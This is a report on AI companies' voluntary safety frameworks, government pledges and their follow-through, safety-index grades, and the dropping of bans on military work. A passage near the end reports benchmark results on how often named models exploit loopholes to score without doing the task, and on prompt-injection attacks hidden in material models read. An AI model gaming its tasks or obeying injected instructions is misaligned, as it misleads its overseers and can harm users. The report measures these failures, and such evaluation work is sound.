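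Anthropic also hoped that other companies would introduce similar policies, which might become industry standards or inform laws. It called this part of the plan a race to the top. The thresholds were also meant to create agreement about risk. If a model could help someone make a biological weapon from start to finish, Anthropic would add safeguards and use what it had learned to persuade other companies and governments to act. Finally, Anthropic hoped for joint action with governments at higher levels of capability, where no single company could provide enough protection, for example against misuse by a hostile state. This relied heavily on the thresholds producing convincing evidence, since governments would need to see the danger before they helped.

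### OpenAI and Google DeepMind publish their own frameworks

OpenAI published its first framework, the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, on 18 December 2023, three months after the RSP. Under the framework, OpenAI scored each model's risk as low, medium, high or critical in four areas: cyberattacks, persuasion, autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It scored each model before and after adding safeguards. OpenAI could not release a model that scored above medium with safeguards, or further develop one that scored critical with them.

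OpenAI improved on the RSP in a few ways. It planned to test models each time their effective compute doubled, so in the earlier example, a model that showed nothing at 99 units would be tested again at 198. It also covered persuasion, which Anthropic did not, and wrote a first definition of every level, including the most dangerous. Its weak point was that the chief executive had the final say unless the board overruled him, and he could act without consulting the company's safety advisory group. OpenAI also let models become more dangerous before training had to stop. A model that could help someone with basic biology training make a weapon would be rated high, and OpenAI could keep making it more capable if it tightened security. Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, thought the framework exceeded expectations but was vague in places and set the critical thresholds too high.

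Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* followed on 17 May 2024. It set seven thresholds, called Critical Capability Levels, for autonomy, biological attacks, cyberattacks and AI research. The thresholds for AI research were unusually clear. One was the ability to speed up progress at a leading laboratory considerably, for example by tripling the pace of algorithmic improvement, and another was the ability to automate the research completely and cheaply. Anthropic had mentioned automated research only in its early guesses about ASL-4.

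In most other respects Google DeepMind promised less. If a model set off a warning before the safeguards were ready, the company would put further work on hold "or implement additional protocols", such as more precise tests. It described several levels of security but put off deciding which level each danger required. It aimed to test models after every sixfold increase in effective compute, with at least a sixfold margin between the warning point and the danger point. If the warning point were 100 units and the danger point 600, a model that set off no warning at 99 would next be tested at 594, just short of the danger point. The company also had no protections yet against an AI system that worked against its own developers. It first addressed that danger in February 2025, as AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025) records.

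*DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is weak and unambitious* compared the framework unfavorably with both of its predecessors. The criticism seems fair for the first version, although Google DeepMind described it as exploratory and planned to have it working by early 2025.

| | Anthropic, September 2023 | OpenAI, December 2023 | Google DeepMind, May 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in effective compute between tests | 4 times | 2 times | 6 times |
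| Condition for release | Experts fail to get catastrophic help from the model | Risk with safeguards is medium or lower | Suitable safeguards, mostly still to be chosen |
| When training stops | Security for the next level is not ready | Risk with safeguards is critical | Security is not ready, unless other protocols will do |
| Who has the final say | Board, on changes to the policy | Chief executive, unless the board overrules him | No named person or body |

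### Imitation or common pressure?

Anthropic counts these frameworks as a success for its plan, and wrote in 2026 that both companies had adopted them "within a few months". Amodei said in a talk at the Council on Foreign Relations that within a few months "the other companies all followed suit", but Google DeepMind took eight months and Meta took 17.

Anthropic gets some of the credit in the frameworks. OpenAI acknowledged other organizations for publishing responsible scaling policies, but linked to ARC Evals' general proposal, not Anthropic's policy. Google DeepMind cited Anthropic in a footnote, alongside OpenAI, METR and British government guidance. METR's *Common elements of frontier AI safety policies* also mentions Magic, a much smaller developer, which promised not to deploy frontier coding models without first testing them for dangerous capabilities and adding safeguards. Magic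 had made no promises to the White House, so its policy is slightly better evidence that the idea was spreading on its own.

The larger companies were also under pressure from governments. OpenAI described its framework as another way of meeting the voluntary commitments it had made to the White House in July 2023, two months before the RSP. In an update for the Paris AI summit, OpenAI (2025) again presented the framework as part of keeping its promises to governments. The British government had asked companies to publish their safety policies before its 2023 summit. Anthropic replied with *Responsible Capability Scaling*, which took its title from the government's name for the approach.

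Google DeepMind used the government's term too. In *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework*, Dragan, King and Dafoe (2024) wrote that the company was following "the emerging approach of Responsible Capability Scaling". They published this four days before a summit in Seoul where companies promised governments that they would produce such frameworks. Google DeepMind could also build on its own research. According to Semafor's *Google DeepMind launches new framework to assess the dangers of AI models*, it had been working on early warnings of dangerous capabilities for over a year, so it had started before Anthropic published the RSP.

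If competition for staff and customers had driven all this, one would expect companies to try to outdo each other. OpenAI did so on the frequency of its tests. But Google DeepMind published last and promised the least, and neither company mentioned recruitment or sales as a reason for its framework. (They might not have admitted it if they had been losing engineers to Anthropic over safety, so this is weak evidence.)

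The most likely explanation is that Anthropic gave the other companies an example to follow, while governments gave them a reason to follow it and a deadline. If so, the other frameworks might have come later or been vaguer without the RSP. But companies that adopt a policy mainly to satisfy governments may lose interest in it when governments do, even if some engineers still prefer a careful employer.

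### What rivals copy and what they leave out

Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, does not think competition can be enough to keep AI companies safe. In "Don't rely on a race to the top", published in *Clear-Eyed AI*, Adler (2025) accepts that it produces some improvements. When ChatGPT became excessively flattering in April 2025, for example, users complained and Sam Altman promised fixes, some of them the same day. But Adler argues that this pressure does not guarantee safety, because every company that can build a dangerous model has to adopt good enough practices, and a race to the top has no effect on a company that ignores it. He cites Meta's 17-month delay as evidence that the race is slow at best. He wants to "lift up the floor" by setting minimum safety practices for all frontier developers.

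The problem is probably worst for expensive practices. In the earlier example with two developers, suppose again that careful firms share a total reward of 1.5, so each gets 0.75 if both are careful. A precaution that costs 0.5 is then worth copying, but one that costs 1 is not, even though a firm would gain by adopting it if it were the only careful one.

The RSP's history fits this fairly well. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all agreed to write thresholds and run tests, which takes skilled people but does not stop a company from selling its best model. A pause could cost far more. OpenAI banned further development only for models that still scored critical after safeguards, and Google DeepMind gave itself an alternative to stopping. Neither repeated Anthropic's promise to arrange its finances so that it could afford a pause.

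Adler acknowledges that, as far as he knows, Anthropic has never claimed a race to the top would be enough. Amodei wanted governments to build on the RSP from the start, and in 2026 he wrote that a race to the bottom driven by commercial competition is "very real". He and Adler seem to differ mainly in how much they expect voluntary imitation to achieve before governments pass laws. Amodei calls its effects "very strong", while Adler thinks it is dangerous to rely on them as AI systems become more capable.

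### Whether the example was worth the added speed

A more basic objection is that a careful company speeds up the race by competing well. Amodei concedes much of this. He writes that a race to the top works better if the careful company leads, because it then has more influence over the others, but that "being ahead also accelerates the field". He says Anthropic has often given up revenue or a substantial part of its lead for its mission, and that it has also made many mistakes.

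Anthropic faced this trade-off before it had sold anything. It had an early version of Claude shortly before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, but held it back, partly to avoid starting a race. OpenAI's release started one anyway. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that holding Claude back had "real commercial consequences", and in TIME's *Inside Anthropic* he said he suspected waiting was right but that it was "not totally clear-cut". One could conclude that a single company's restraint achieves little, which is an argument for competing and trying to influence the others. Critics reply that Anthropic's founders helped create this situation. Before leaving OpenAI, Amodei and several of the other founders had built GPT-3, the 2020 language model that led other laboratories to build larger ones.

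Anthropic was less restrained later, when it released Claude 3. *Was releasing Claude 3 net negative* considers what might happen if OpenAI responded to a strong Anthropic release by launching its next model three months early. OpenAI would probably not shorten training, because it would need a better model than Claude 3, but it might shorten safety testing or product development. Less testing might do little harm if the next model was not very dangerous, but it could set a precedent for later models that were.

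Under the 2013 race model, Anthropic's founding would increase the risk of disaster. If two identical teams are racing, with enmity and µ both equal to 1 and no team aware of its own or any other team's capability, adding a third team raises the chance of disaster from 50% to 67%. Anthropic's defenders can reasonably answer that the model leaves out the recruits, published techniques and laws they were counting on. These benefits would have to outweigh the harm from extra competition, and nobody has measured either well. Amodei says that Anthropic's track record "validates the overall strategy", but to judge that claim, one would need to know how the other companies would have behaved without Anthropic.

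It is also unclear how much of the benefit depends on leading the field. Amodei says in a footnote that the race to the top still works to some extent for a company that is not leading, though less powerfully. When Anthropic published the RSP, for example, Claude 2 was generally considered weaker than OpenAI's GPT-4, yet OpenAI produced a similar policy within three months. The idea for the RSP came from ARC Evals, which did not build frontier models.

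Anthropic showed that a company could adopt such a policy and stay in business, which ARC Evals, as an outside group, could not have done. To show this, Anthropic had to be a serious competitor, but it did not need the most capable model. The case for taking the lead therefore depends on the extra influence that Amodei thinks a leader has, and he does not estimate how large that influence is.

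## 2023 to 2026: Pledges made to governments, and how far they were kept

While Anthropic was trying to raise standards by example, governments were directly asking AI companies for promises. Companies made one set to the White House, starting in July 2023, and another to Britain and South Korea, starting in May 2024. Twenty-six companies signed at least one set, and ten signed both. Because signatories ranging from Anthropic to chipmakers and phone makers made the same promises, researchers can compare what each did next.

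### Eight promises to the White House

Seven companies made the first pledges on 21 July 2023: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* announced them alongside plans for an executive order and legislation. Eight more companies, including IBM, Nvidia and Palantir, signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024 (Wang, Huang and colleagues, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, 2025).

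The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) lists eight commitments. Before each major release, a company would have its own staff and outside experts attack the model to find dangerous behaviour (red-teaming). It would share information about risks with other companies and governments. It would protect its unreleased model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, because anyone who steals them can run the model. It would reward outsiders who report flaws, help users recognise AI-generated sound and images, and publish a report on every significant new model. It would also study harms to society, such as bias, and use AI on problems such as cancer and climate change.

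Where the July text referred to particular models, it covered only those "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". Read literally, this meant that a company that never took the lead would never have to report on its models. In September the White House changed the comparison to each company's own most advanced model, which closed most of this gap.

The companies said they would start immediately and intended to continue until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. The White House set no dates for particular steps. The Associated Press, in PBS's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements* (2023), noted that the pledges did not say who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable.

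Outsiders can see whether a company publishes a report, pays people who find flaws, or marks its images as AI-generated, but they have a much harder time finding out who has access to the model weights, how hard the staff tried to break a model, or what the company told a rival in private.

### The Seoul commitments

On 21 May 2024, at a summit hosted by Britain and South Korea, 16 companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* highlighted the companies' geographical spread. The signatories included the large American companies, Mistral from France, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, Naver and Samsung from South Korea, and Zhipu from China. 01.AI, Magic, MiniMax and Nvidia signed later.

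Unlike the White House pledges, the Seoul commitments had a deadline. Each company had to publish "a safety framework focused on severe risks" by the next summit, in France in February 2025, according to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*. The framework would set thresholds for intolerable risk and describe how the company would stay below them. Companies on three continents had now promised governments the kind of if-then commitment that three companies had earlier adopted on their own.

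The strictest term is in the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), in which companies promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if their safeguards could not "keep risks below the thresholds". This covers both training and release, and it makes no exception for a company whose rivals continue to develop or deploy theirs.

But each company set its own thresholds. At the same summit, 27 countries and the European Union agreed to aim to develop shared ones, according to the law firm Freshfields. Until those existed, a company could keep its promise by choosing a threshold that its models were unlikely to reach.

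Anyone can check whether a framework exists and contains thresholds. If a company also publishes its test results, outsiders can compare them with the thresholds. The promise to stop is much harder to check, because the model may never be released and the company judges whether its own safeguards are good enough.

Even Britain, which had its own testers, had trouble getting the access developers had promised. At the British summit in 2023, four major developers agreed to open their systems to testing before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cites a Politico report from late April 2024 that three of the four had not yet given Britain's AI Safety Institute that access. When the magazine asked the British government whether voluntary commitments were enough, officials replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves".

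### Scoring the White House pledges

Wang and colleagues made the most systematic attempt to find out whether companies had kept their commitments to the White House. They broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats, and applied each to all 16 companies. A company earned a point only if it had published adequate evidence itself by 31 December 2024. Leaks, journalism and outside analysis did not count. Two researchers scored every answer separately and agreed on 363 of the 480, or 75.6%. The whole team settled the rest by discussion.

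The average score was 53.3%. OpenAI came first with 83.3%, or 25 points out of 30, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 76.7% and Microsoft with 73.3%. Apple came last with 13.3%, although it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0%, and those that signed in September averaged 44.6%. Six of the seven July signatories belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for developers of advanced AI, and these were also the six highest scorers. The seventh, Inflection, scored 36.7%, below the September group's average. Signing early therefore seems to matter less than being a large developer with staff employed to write safety reports, or belonging to a forum that publishes guidance on keeping such commitments.

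Companies scored highest on marking AI-generated sound and images, averaging 92.2%, but half of them made no such content and automatically got full marks. The eight that did make it averaged 83.9%, still higher than the average for any other commitment. Full marks on the four questions about this commitment gave each of the other eight companies four points, as many as Apple earned in total. Without those questions, Palantir's score would fall from 36.7% to about 27%.

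Every company reported what its models could do, and Wang and colleagues observe that the market clearly rewards this. Describing a model's abilities also advertises it, so the companies would probably have done so even if they had not promised the White House they would.

The worst-kept promise, at least on public evidence, was to protect model weights. Eleven companies scored zero, and the highest scorers, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, got two points out of three. (The paper gives the average as both 17% and 22.9%. Only 17% is possible, because the other five companies scored at most two points each, which limits the average to 20.8%.) The promise to reward outsiders who report problems had the next-lowest average, 34.4%, with eight companies scoring zero. Secrecy does little to excuse those scores, because a reward attracts reports only if people know about it.

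Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared private information with the government, through agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute test their models. They were also the only companies whose red-teaming covered every danger on the White House's list. No company earned the point for helping the public understand AI.

The pattern roughly matches the two-developer example. Companies did well where customers could see the result or where the companies benefited anyway, and badly where the work was expensive and hidden. The match is only rough because running a reward scheme costs a company like Apple or Nvidia very little.

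### A model that arrived before its report

A yes-or-no score for publishing a report does not show whether it came out in time to be useful. On 25 March 2025 Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, without the usual document describing the model and its safety tests. Google told the news site TechCrunch that it had tested the model for safety, that the release was experimental, and that it would publish the document when the model became generally available. It published one on 16 April, about three weeks after the release.

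In the White House text, companies promised reports "for all new significant model public releases", but the text sets no deadline for them. Google could therefore argue that it had technically kept its promise. But the public was already using the model, and a company that can call any release experimental can decide for itself when the obligation begins. A safety report is most useful before release, when someone who finds a serious problem in it can still ask the company to wait.

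### How many companies published a framework

METR found that only three of the 16 original signatories had detailed frameworks before the Seoul summit. Shortly after the February 2025 deadline, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed seven signatories that had published nothing suitable. Of two others, IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. The remaining 11 of the 20 eventual signatories had a framework.

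The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group that tracks companies' promises, applied a stricter test by asking whether each of the original 16 companies had met every part of the pledge. It concluded that most had not, including Mistral, Meta and xAI. Meta and xAI had published frameworks, so this disagreement is partly about what counts as keeping the pledge.

According to METR, 12 companies had published a framework by December 2025. Six signatories still had none: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. Eight companies published their first framework between the summit and the weeks after the deadline, and only one, Nvidia, did so in the nine months that followed.

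Adoption of frameworks nearly stopped soon after the deadline. This fits the view that governments, more than competitors, led companies to write most of these documents. If companies had mainly been keeping up with rivals, each new framework should have put more pressure on those without one. The evidence is not conclusive, because the last six may have been the companies least interested in the subject.

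Some of the frameworks also leave out what the companies had promised. In its December 2025 comparison, METR found capability thresholds in nine of the 12. Nine gave conditions for holding back a release, and eight gave conditions for halting development. The lists overlap less than one might expect:

| What the framework says about stopping | Companies |
|---|---|
| When to halt development and when to hold back a release | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42, Microsoft |
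| Only when to hold back a release | Amazon, Naver, xAI |
| Only when to halt development | Magic, Nvidia |
| Neither | Cohere |

By METR's count, six of the 20 signatories had a framework that covered both parts of the Seoul promise nearly a year after the frameworks were due. The 12 frameworks were most alike in the elements that let a company continue its work. All of them described safeguards for released models, some form of accountability, and how the company might change the policy.

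### Grades for nine companies

METR recorded whether a framework contained a given element. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), experts judge how good the element is, among other things. The July 2026 edition covers nine companies, using evidence gathered up to 3 June. It has 37 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and information sharing.

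The institute sent seven outside experts a file on each company, drawn from public documents, journalism, benchmark results and a 35-question survey. Each expert gave grades from A to F in the areas they knew about, and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the experts' grades in each area and then averaged the six area scores, using the American scale where an A is worth 4 and an F 0.

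| Company | Grade, December 2025 | Grade, July 2026 | Score, July 2026 | Seoul framework by December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 | Yes |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 | Yes |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 | Yes |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) | D | D- | 0.88 | No |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | 0.87 | Did not sign |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 | Yes |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 | Did not sign |
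| Mistral | Not graded | F | 0.33 | No |

The highest grade in any area was Anthropic's B+ for information sharing. Grades were lowest for existential safety, which covers plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. No company scored above a D+ in that area, and six of the nine failed.

xAI published a safety framework but received a D for safety frameworks from the institute. METR credited xAI with capability thresholds and conditions for holding back a release. The institute judged that xAI had no procedure connecting a breached threshold to a decision about release, which made the thresholds "effectively non-binding". Z.ai, which had not published a framework, received a D-, which the institute attributes largely to Chinese regulation.

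### Silence and paperwork

Wang and colleagues could score only what companies disclosed, and most of the White House commitments did not require disclosure. A company with excellent security would score poorly if it published little about it. If only half of the companies with a given safeguard published evidence of it, a score of 17% would mean that about a third of all the companies had it.

A company's silence is still some evidence that it did not keep its pledge, especially when disclosure takes little effort. For each of the three weight-security questions, at least one company had published adequate evidence, so some disclosure was evidently possible without helping thieves. Several signatories had less to protect because they mostly did not develop models, and Wang and colleagues thought it odd to ask such companies for more security around model weights.

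The Future of Life Institute acknowledges the same difficulty. It cannot easily tell a secretive company from a negligent one, cannot assess how much a company spends on protecting its weights, and has to assume that official reports are true. Its survey lets companies fill the gaps, but only five replied: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai. These were also the top five in the ranking. Careful companies are probably more willing to answer, and answering probably also raises a company's grade.

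Mistral disputes the comparison, telling AFP that the index does not suit its approach of releasing models that anyone can download and modify, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. The objection has some merit, because a developer of open models cannot withdraw one after release or monitor everyone who uses it. But this makes testing before release more important, and it does not explain why Mistral had not published the framework it promised in Seoul.

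A high score can also be misleading. Every company that Wang and colleagues studied got a point for joining a forum on AI safety, because all 16 belonged to a government consortium. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-protection groups, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. The researchers gave credit for constructive steps even when a company's other behaviour contradicted them, which made the scoring consistent but generous.

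OpenAI came first in the White House study and Anthropic first in the index, with Google third in both. The agreement between the two rankings is limited evidence, because both rely heavily on what the companies publish. Tests of the models themselves are a better check. The AI safety company Gray Swan launched a tracker based on such tests on 1 December 2026, described in iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. One of its 17 benchmarks measures how often a model exploits a loophole to score well without doing its assigned task.

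OpenAI and Anthropic models took the top seven places on that test. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8% of the time, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 cheated 4.1% of the time. xAI's Grok 4.7 cheated 50.9% of the time, consistent with its failing grade, but Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash did worse, at 62.8%. Google had the best results of any developer on another test, which hides malicious instructions in material the model reads. Attackers succeeded against its Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time within 15 attempts, compared with 94.3% for an open model from Nvidia.

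These results support the broad ranking of companies but suggest that a customer can learn little about a particular model from a single grade. Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's chief scientist, hopes that the tracker will set off a "race to the top". The tracker might do so for behaviour that a benchmark can measure, but it would not show how well a company guards its weights or whether the company would stop training a dangerous model.

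### Whether the laggards caught up

If there is a race to the top, the companies at the bottom should move towards the level of those at the top, which should not get worse. The Future of Life Institute's first index, in 2024, graded six companies. Anthropic got a C and the other five got D+ or lower, including an F for Meta, according to an *IEEE Spectrum* article quoted in a forum post titled *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have since risen to C, and Meta rose to D and then D+. All three moved closer to Anthropic's level, as expected in a race to the top.

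The other companies did not follow. When the institute published its December 2025 edition, Cumming (2025) announced in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* that the top performers had widened the gap. Between that edition and the next, one of the eight companies in both improved its grade, three kept theirs and four received lower ones. The gap grew because the worst grade among those eight fell from D- to F while the best grade stayed at C+.

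Some of this movement may come from the index itself. OpenAI missed a C+ by 0.02, so its lower grade means little. The institute added a reviewer and two indicators, on safety incidents and on military use. For the first time, xAI did not return the survey, which probably lowered its score. But the new indicators affect only one of the six areas, and xAI's overall score fell by at least 0.35. To explain that fall alone, xAI's score in that area would have had to drop by more than two full grades. A real decline, or at least a decline in what xAI was willing to disclose, seems more likely.

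Meta's improvement is the best evidence in these figures for a race to the top. But the institute notes that Meta, xAI and the three leaders all published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached in Europe and the United States. Meta might have been responding to Anthropic's example, to the new laws, or to both, and it is impossible to tell which from the grades.

By July 2026, the institute found, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped their most demanding pledge, which was to pause on their own. Some did so by making a pause depend on what competitors do. These are four of the six companies whose frameworks had covered both halves of the Seoul promise, and the changes brought them closer to the companies that had done less. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) interpreted the findings as a sign that the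 voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had put a durable alternative in place. The four companies were still publishing more about their testing than almost anyone else in the industry.

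## 2018 to 2025: Pledges against military work, and their withdrawal

Safety frameworks cover risks such as terrorists using a model or humans losing control of it. Developers also have usage policies, which restrict how customers use their models, and some of the largest potential customers are armed forces. Google, OpenAI and Meta each had a rule against some or all military work, which each removed or narrowed between January 2024 and February 2025. By July 2025, four frontier developers had Pentagon contracts.

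### Project Maven

Google adopted its rule after a staff revolt over Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone video. The company had signed a contract for the project in September 2017. Its software picked out vehicles and other objects, tracked their movements and passed the results to the military. The project covered thousands of hours of footage from Iraq and Syria, according to SiliconANGLE (2018). Google called its part "nonoffensive" because the software would not fly drones or launch weapons. But Castelino (2018) noted in *Google Renounces AI Work on Weapons* that the same abilities could improve the targeting of drone strikes.

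Gizmodo and The Intercept revealed the contract in March 2018. The Intercept (2018) reported that several thousand employees signed a letter of protest, nearly a dozen resigned, and more than 700 academics signed their own letter. The employees wrote that Google "should not be in the business of war" and asked for a policy that neither the company nor its contractors would ever build warfare technology. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Over 4000 Google employees oppose development of machine-learning software* (2018) reprints part of their letter. They expected the contract to damage Google's brand and its "ability to compete for talent". They also rejected the defence that Google only supplied a tool: "We cannot outsource the moral responsibility of our technologies to third parties."

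Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, first tried to calm the staff by telling them in April that Google was drafting ethical principles and would not take on similar projects without them, according to Fortune (2018). On 1 June she announced that Google would let the Maven contract lapse in March 2019, which was a real sacrifice. Maven was part of Greene's push to sell cloud services to the government, a lucrative business in which Google was competing with Amazon, as Bloomberg reported in Fortune's *Google Won’t Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018).

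Project Maven is one of the clearest cases of employees changing an AI company's conduct. They influenced Google much as Amodei says recruits influence Anthropic's rivals. Their effect was limited, however, because Google had not promised to refuse other military AI contracts.

### What Google ruled out

A week later Google published its AI Principles, which it called "concrete standards" that would govern its research and business decisions. Google said it would not design or deploy AI for weapons or other technologies "whose principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate ...", or for technologies that gather or use information for surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms". It also ruled out technologies likely to cause overall harm and those whose purpose contravened widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

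Google promised to keep working with armed forces on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue, and to look for more such work.

The principles might not have excluded Maven. Injury is not the principal purpose of software that finds a truck in a video, and whether the software "directly" facilitates injury depends on how many steps separate it from a missile strike. Google would have decided whether the project qualified, and it already considered the project nonoffensive. The rule on surveillance referred to norms that Google did not name. Kelleher (2018) called the pledge vague in the headline *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence*, and Mcgregor and Ng (2018), in *Google's new principles on AI need to be better*, wanted stronger protection for human rights.

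Still, the weapons rule had no exception for cases where the benefits "substantially outweigh the risks", an exception Google allowed for other technologies with a material risk of harm.

### The reversals of 2024 and 2025

OpenAI's rule was broader than Google's. Until 10 January 2024, its usage policy barred activity with a "high risk of physical harm", including "weapons development" and "military and warfare". The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024) was the first report that OpenAI had removed the latter phrase. In the new version, OpenAI told customers not to use its service to harm themselves or others, and gave weapons development as an example.

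OpenAI said it had rewritten the policy to make it clearer. But The Decoder reported that OpenAI's spokesperson would not say whether the ban on harming others covered military use in general, so the new text was less clear than the old on the most important point. OpenAI gave Army Technology a better reason for the change. It was already working with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, on tools to secure open-source software, and it was unsure whether the word "military" ruled this out. That was a problem with the old wording, but an exception for defensive cybersecurity would have solved it.

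Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group often critical of technology companies, called the new language vague and questioned how OpenAI would enforce it. She also objected to its timing, because armed forces were then using AI to choose targets in Gaza. Palazzolo, in *ChatGPT Coming To an Army Near You*, pointed to the revenue OpenAI could earn under the narrower rule by selling to the defence market, where its models might help analysts interpret data or write software.

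Meta's terms for Llama, a family of models that anyone can download, prohibited military and warfare uses. On 4 November 2024 Meta kept the ban but made an exception for American defence and national security agencies and for contractors such as Lockheed Martin and Palantir. Days earlier, the press had reported that researchers linked to China's army had adapted an older Llama model for military use. Meta could not easily stop them because they already had the weights, so its ban had mainly restrained people willing to obey it.

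Three days after Meta's announcement, Anthropic, Palantir and Amazon's cloud business said they would supply Claude to American intelligence and defence agencies. Palantir is a data analytics company approved to handle classified work. Anthropic had no blanket pledge against serving military customers. In June 2024 it had begun granting selected government agencies exceptions to its usage policy, for example to let them analyse foreign intelligence, but it still barred weapons design and domestic surveillance.

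In December 2024 OpenAI partnered with Anduril, a maker of drones and other military equipment, to improve systems that defend American forces against drone attacks. OpenAI presented the work as protecting people. In January of that year, however, it had told Army Technology that customers could not use its tools to develop weapons or to "destroy property". A drone is property, and most people would call a system that shoots one down a weapon. OpenAI must have read its policy as covering only harm to people, or only attack and not defence. Either reading is defensible, but the wording customers had seen did not include either limit.

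Google removed its entire list of excluded applications on 4 February 2025. The list had still been online on 30 January, according to a news report carried by Jewish World Review. Google instead promised "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms" in line with its users' goals, social responsibility, and international law and human rights. Quartz compared this wording with the old exclusions. Google wrote in *Responsible AI* that it would assess whether the benefits of specific work "substantially outweigh potential risks". It had previously applied this test to risky technology in general, and the test now covered weapons too.

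In the same post, Google announced a stronger version of its Frontier Safety Framework, so it tightened its rules on catastrophic accidents and misuse on the same day it loosened its rules on weapons. Whether its safety standards rose or fell depends on whether "safety" includes an army's use of a model that works as intended.

### Contracts, ceilings and money

The Pentagon awarded OpenAI a contract in June 2025 and announced awards to Anthropic, Google and Elon Musk's company xAI on 14 July. Each of the four awards was worth up to $200 million, according to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025). The aim was to develop "agentic" uses of AI, in which a model carries out a task with many steps instead of answering a single question.

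The Washington Times reported that OpenAI's blog post about its award focused on healthcare for service members, procurement data and cyber defence. The Pentagon's description of the award put "warfighting" first.

The four ceilings, which are the most the Pentagon may spend, add up to $800 million. The Pentagon committed $1,999,998 to each of the three July winners at the time of the award, according to the Department of War's *Contracts For Jul. 14, 2025* (2025). (One notice names AIQ Phase LLC, which by elimination is presumably xAI's.) OpenAI had also received just under $2 million in June (Breaking Defense, 2025). Commitments to the four companies totaled about $8 million, or 1% of the combined ceiling.

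The sums committed under these agreements seem to have grown little. HigherGov's contract database entry *HQ08832590012* shows that the total committed to OpenAI was still $2 million on 31 March 2026, after an amendment had extended the agreement by a year and raised its potential value by one dollar. The entries for Anthropic, *HQ08832590014*, and Google, *HQ08832590013*, showed the same total in August 2025. HigherGov also records that US Cyber Command committed $3.5 million to OpenAI in October 2025 for "AI platform training", more than had been committed under the company's much better-known contract. These entries do not cover all spending, because agencies can also pay for a model through a contractor such as Palantir.

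AI companies charged the government almost nothing for ordinary use. Under a September 2025 deal, a federal agency could buy xAI's model Grok for 42 cents, while OpenAI charged $1 a year for ChatGPT, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s Grok AI Cleared for Use Across US Government Agencies* (2025). The companies presumably wanted users and later contracts, so their revenue is a poor measure of how much the government relied on them.

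Developers also built models for classified work. Anthropic's Claude Gov models, announced in June 2025, refuse less often than its public models when they handle classified material. OpenAI offered the Pentagon custom models for national security "on a limited basis", according to TechSpot's *OpenAI lands $200 million Pentagon contract to develop AI for national security*, and had its models running at the Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia national laboratories. CDAO was by then providing AI models inside the Maven Smart System, which grew out of the project Google had left. By March 2026, according to *A Guide to the Pentagon’s Dance With Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026), the Pentagon was using Anthropic's technology to analyse imagery and other intelligence data, which is close to the work Google's employees had refused to do.

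The most widespread use was more routine. On 9 December 2025 the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, a website that gives its workforce access to commercial models, starting with Google's Gemini. The site is cleared for sensitive but unclassified information, according to the Department of War's *The War Department Unleashes AI on New GenAI.mil Platform* (2025). Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told a conference that three million people would have AI on their desktops by the end of the week and that the department had "very little to show" for the previous five years, DefenseScoop (2025) reported.

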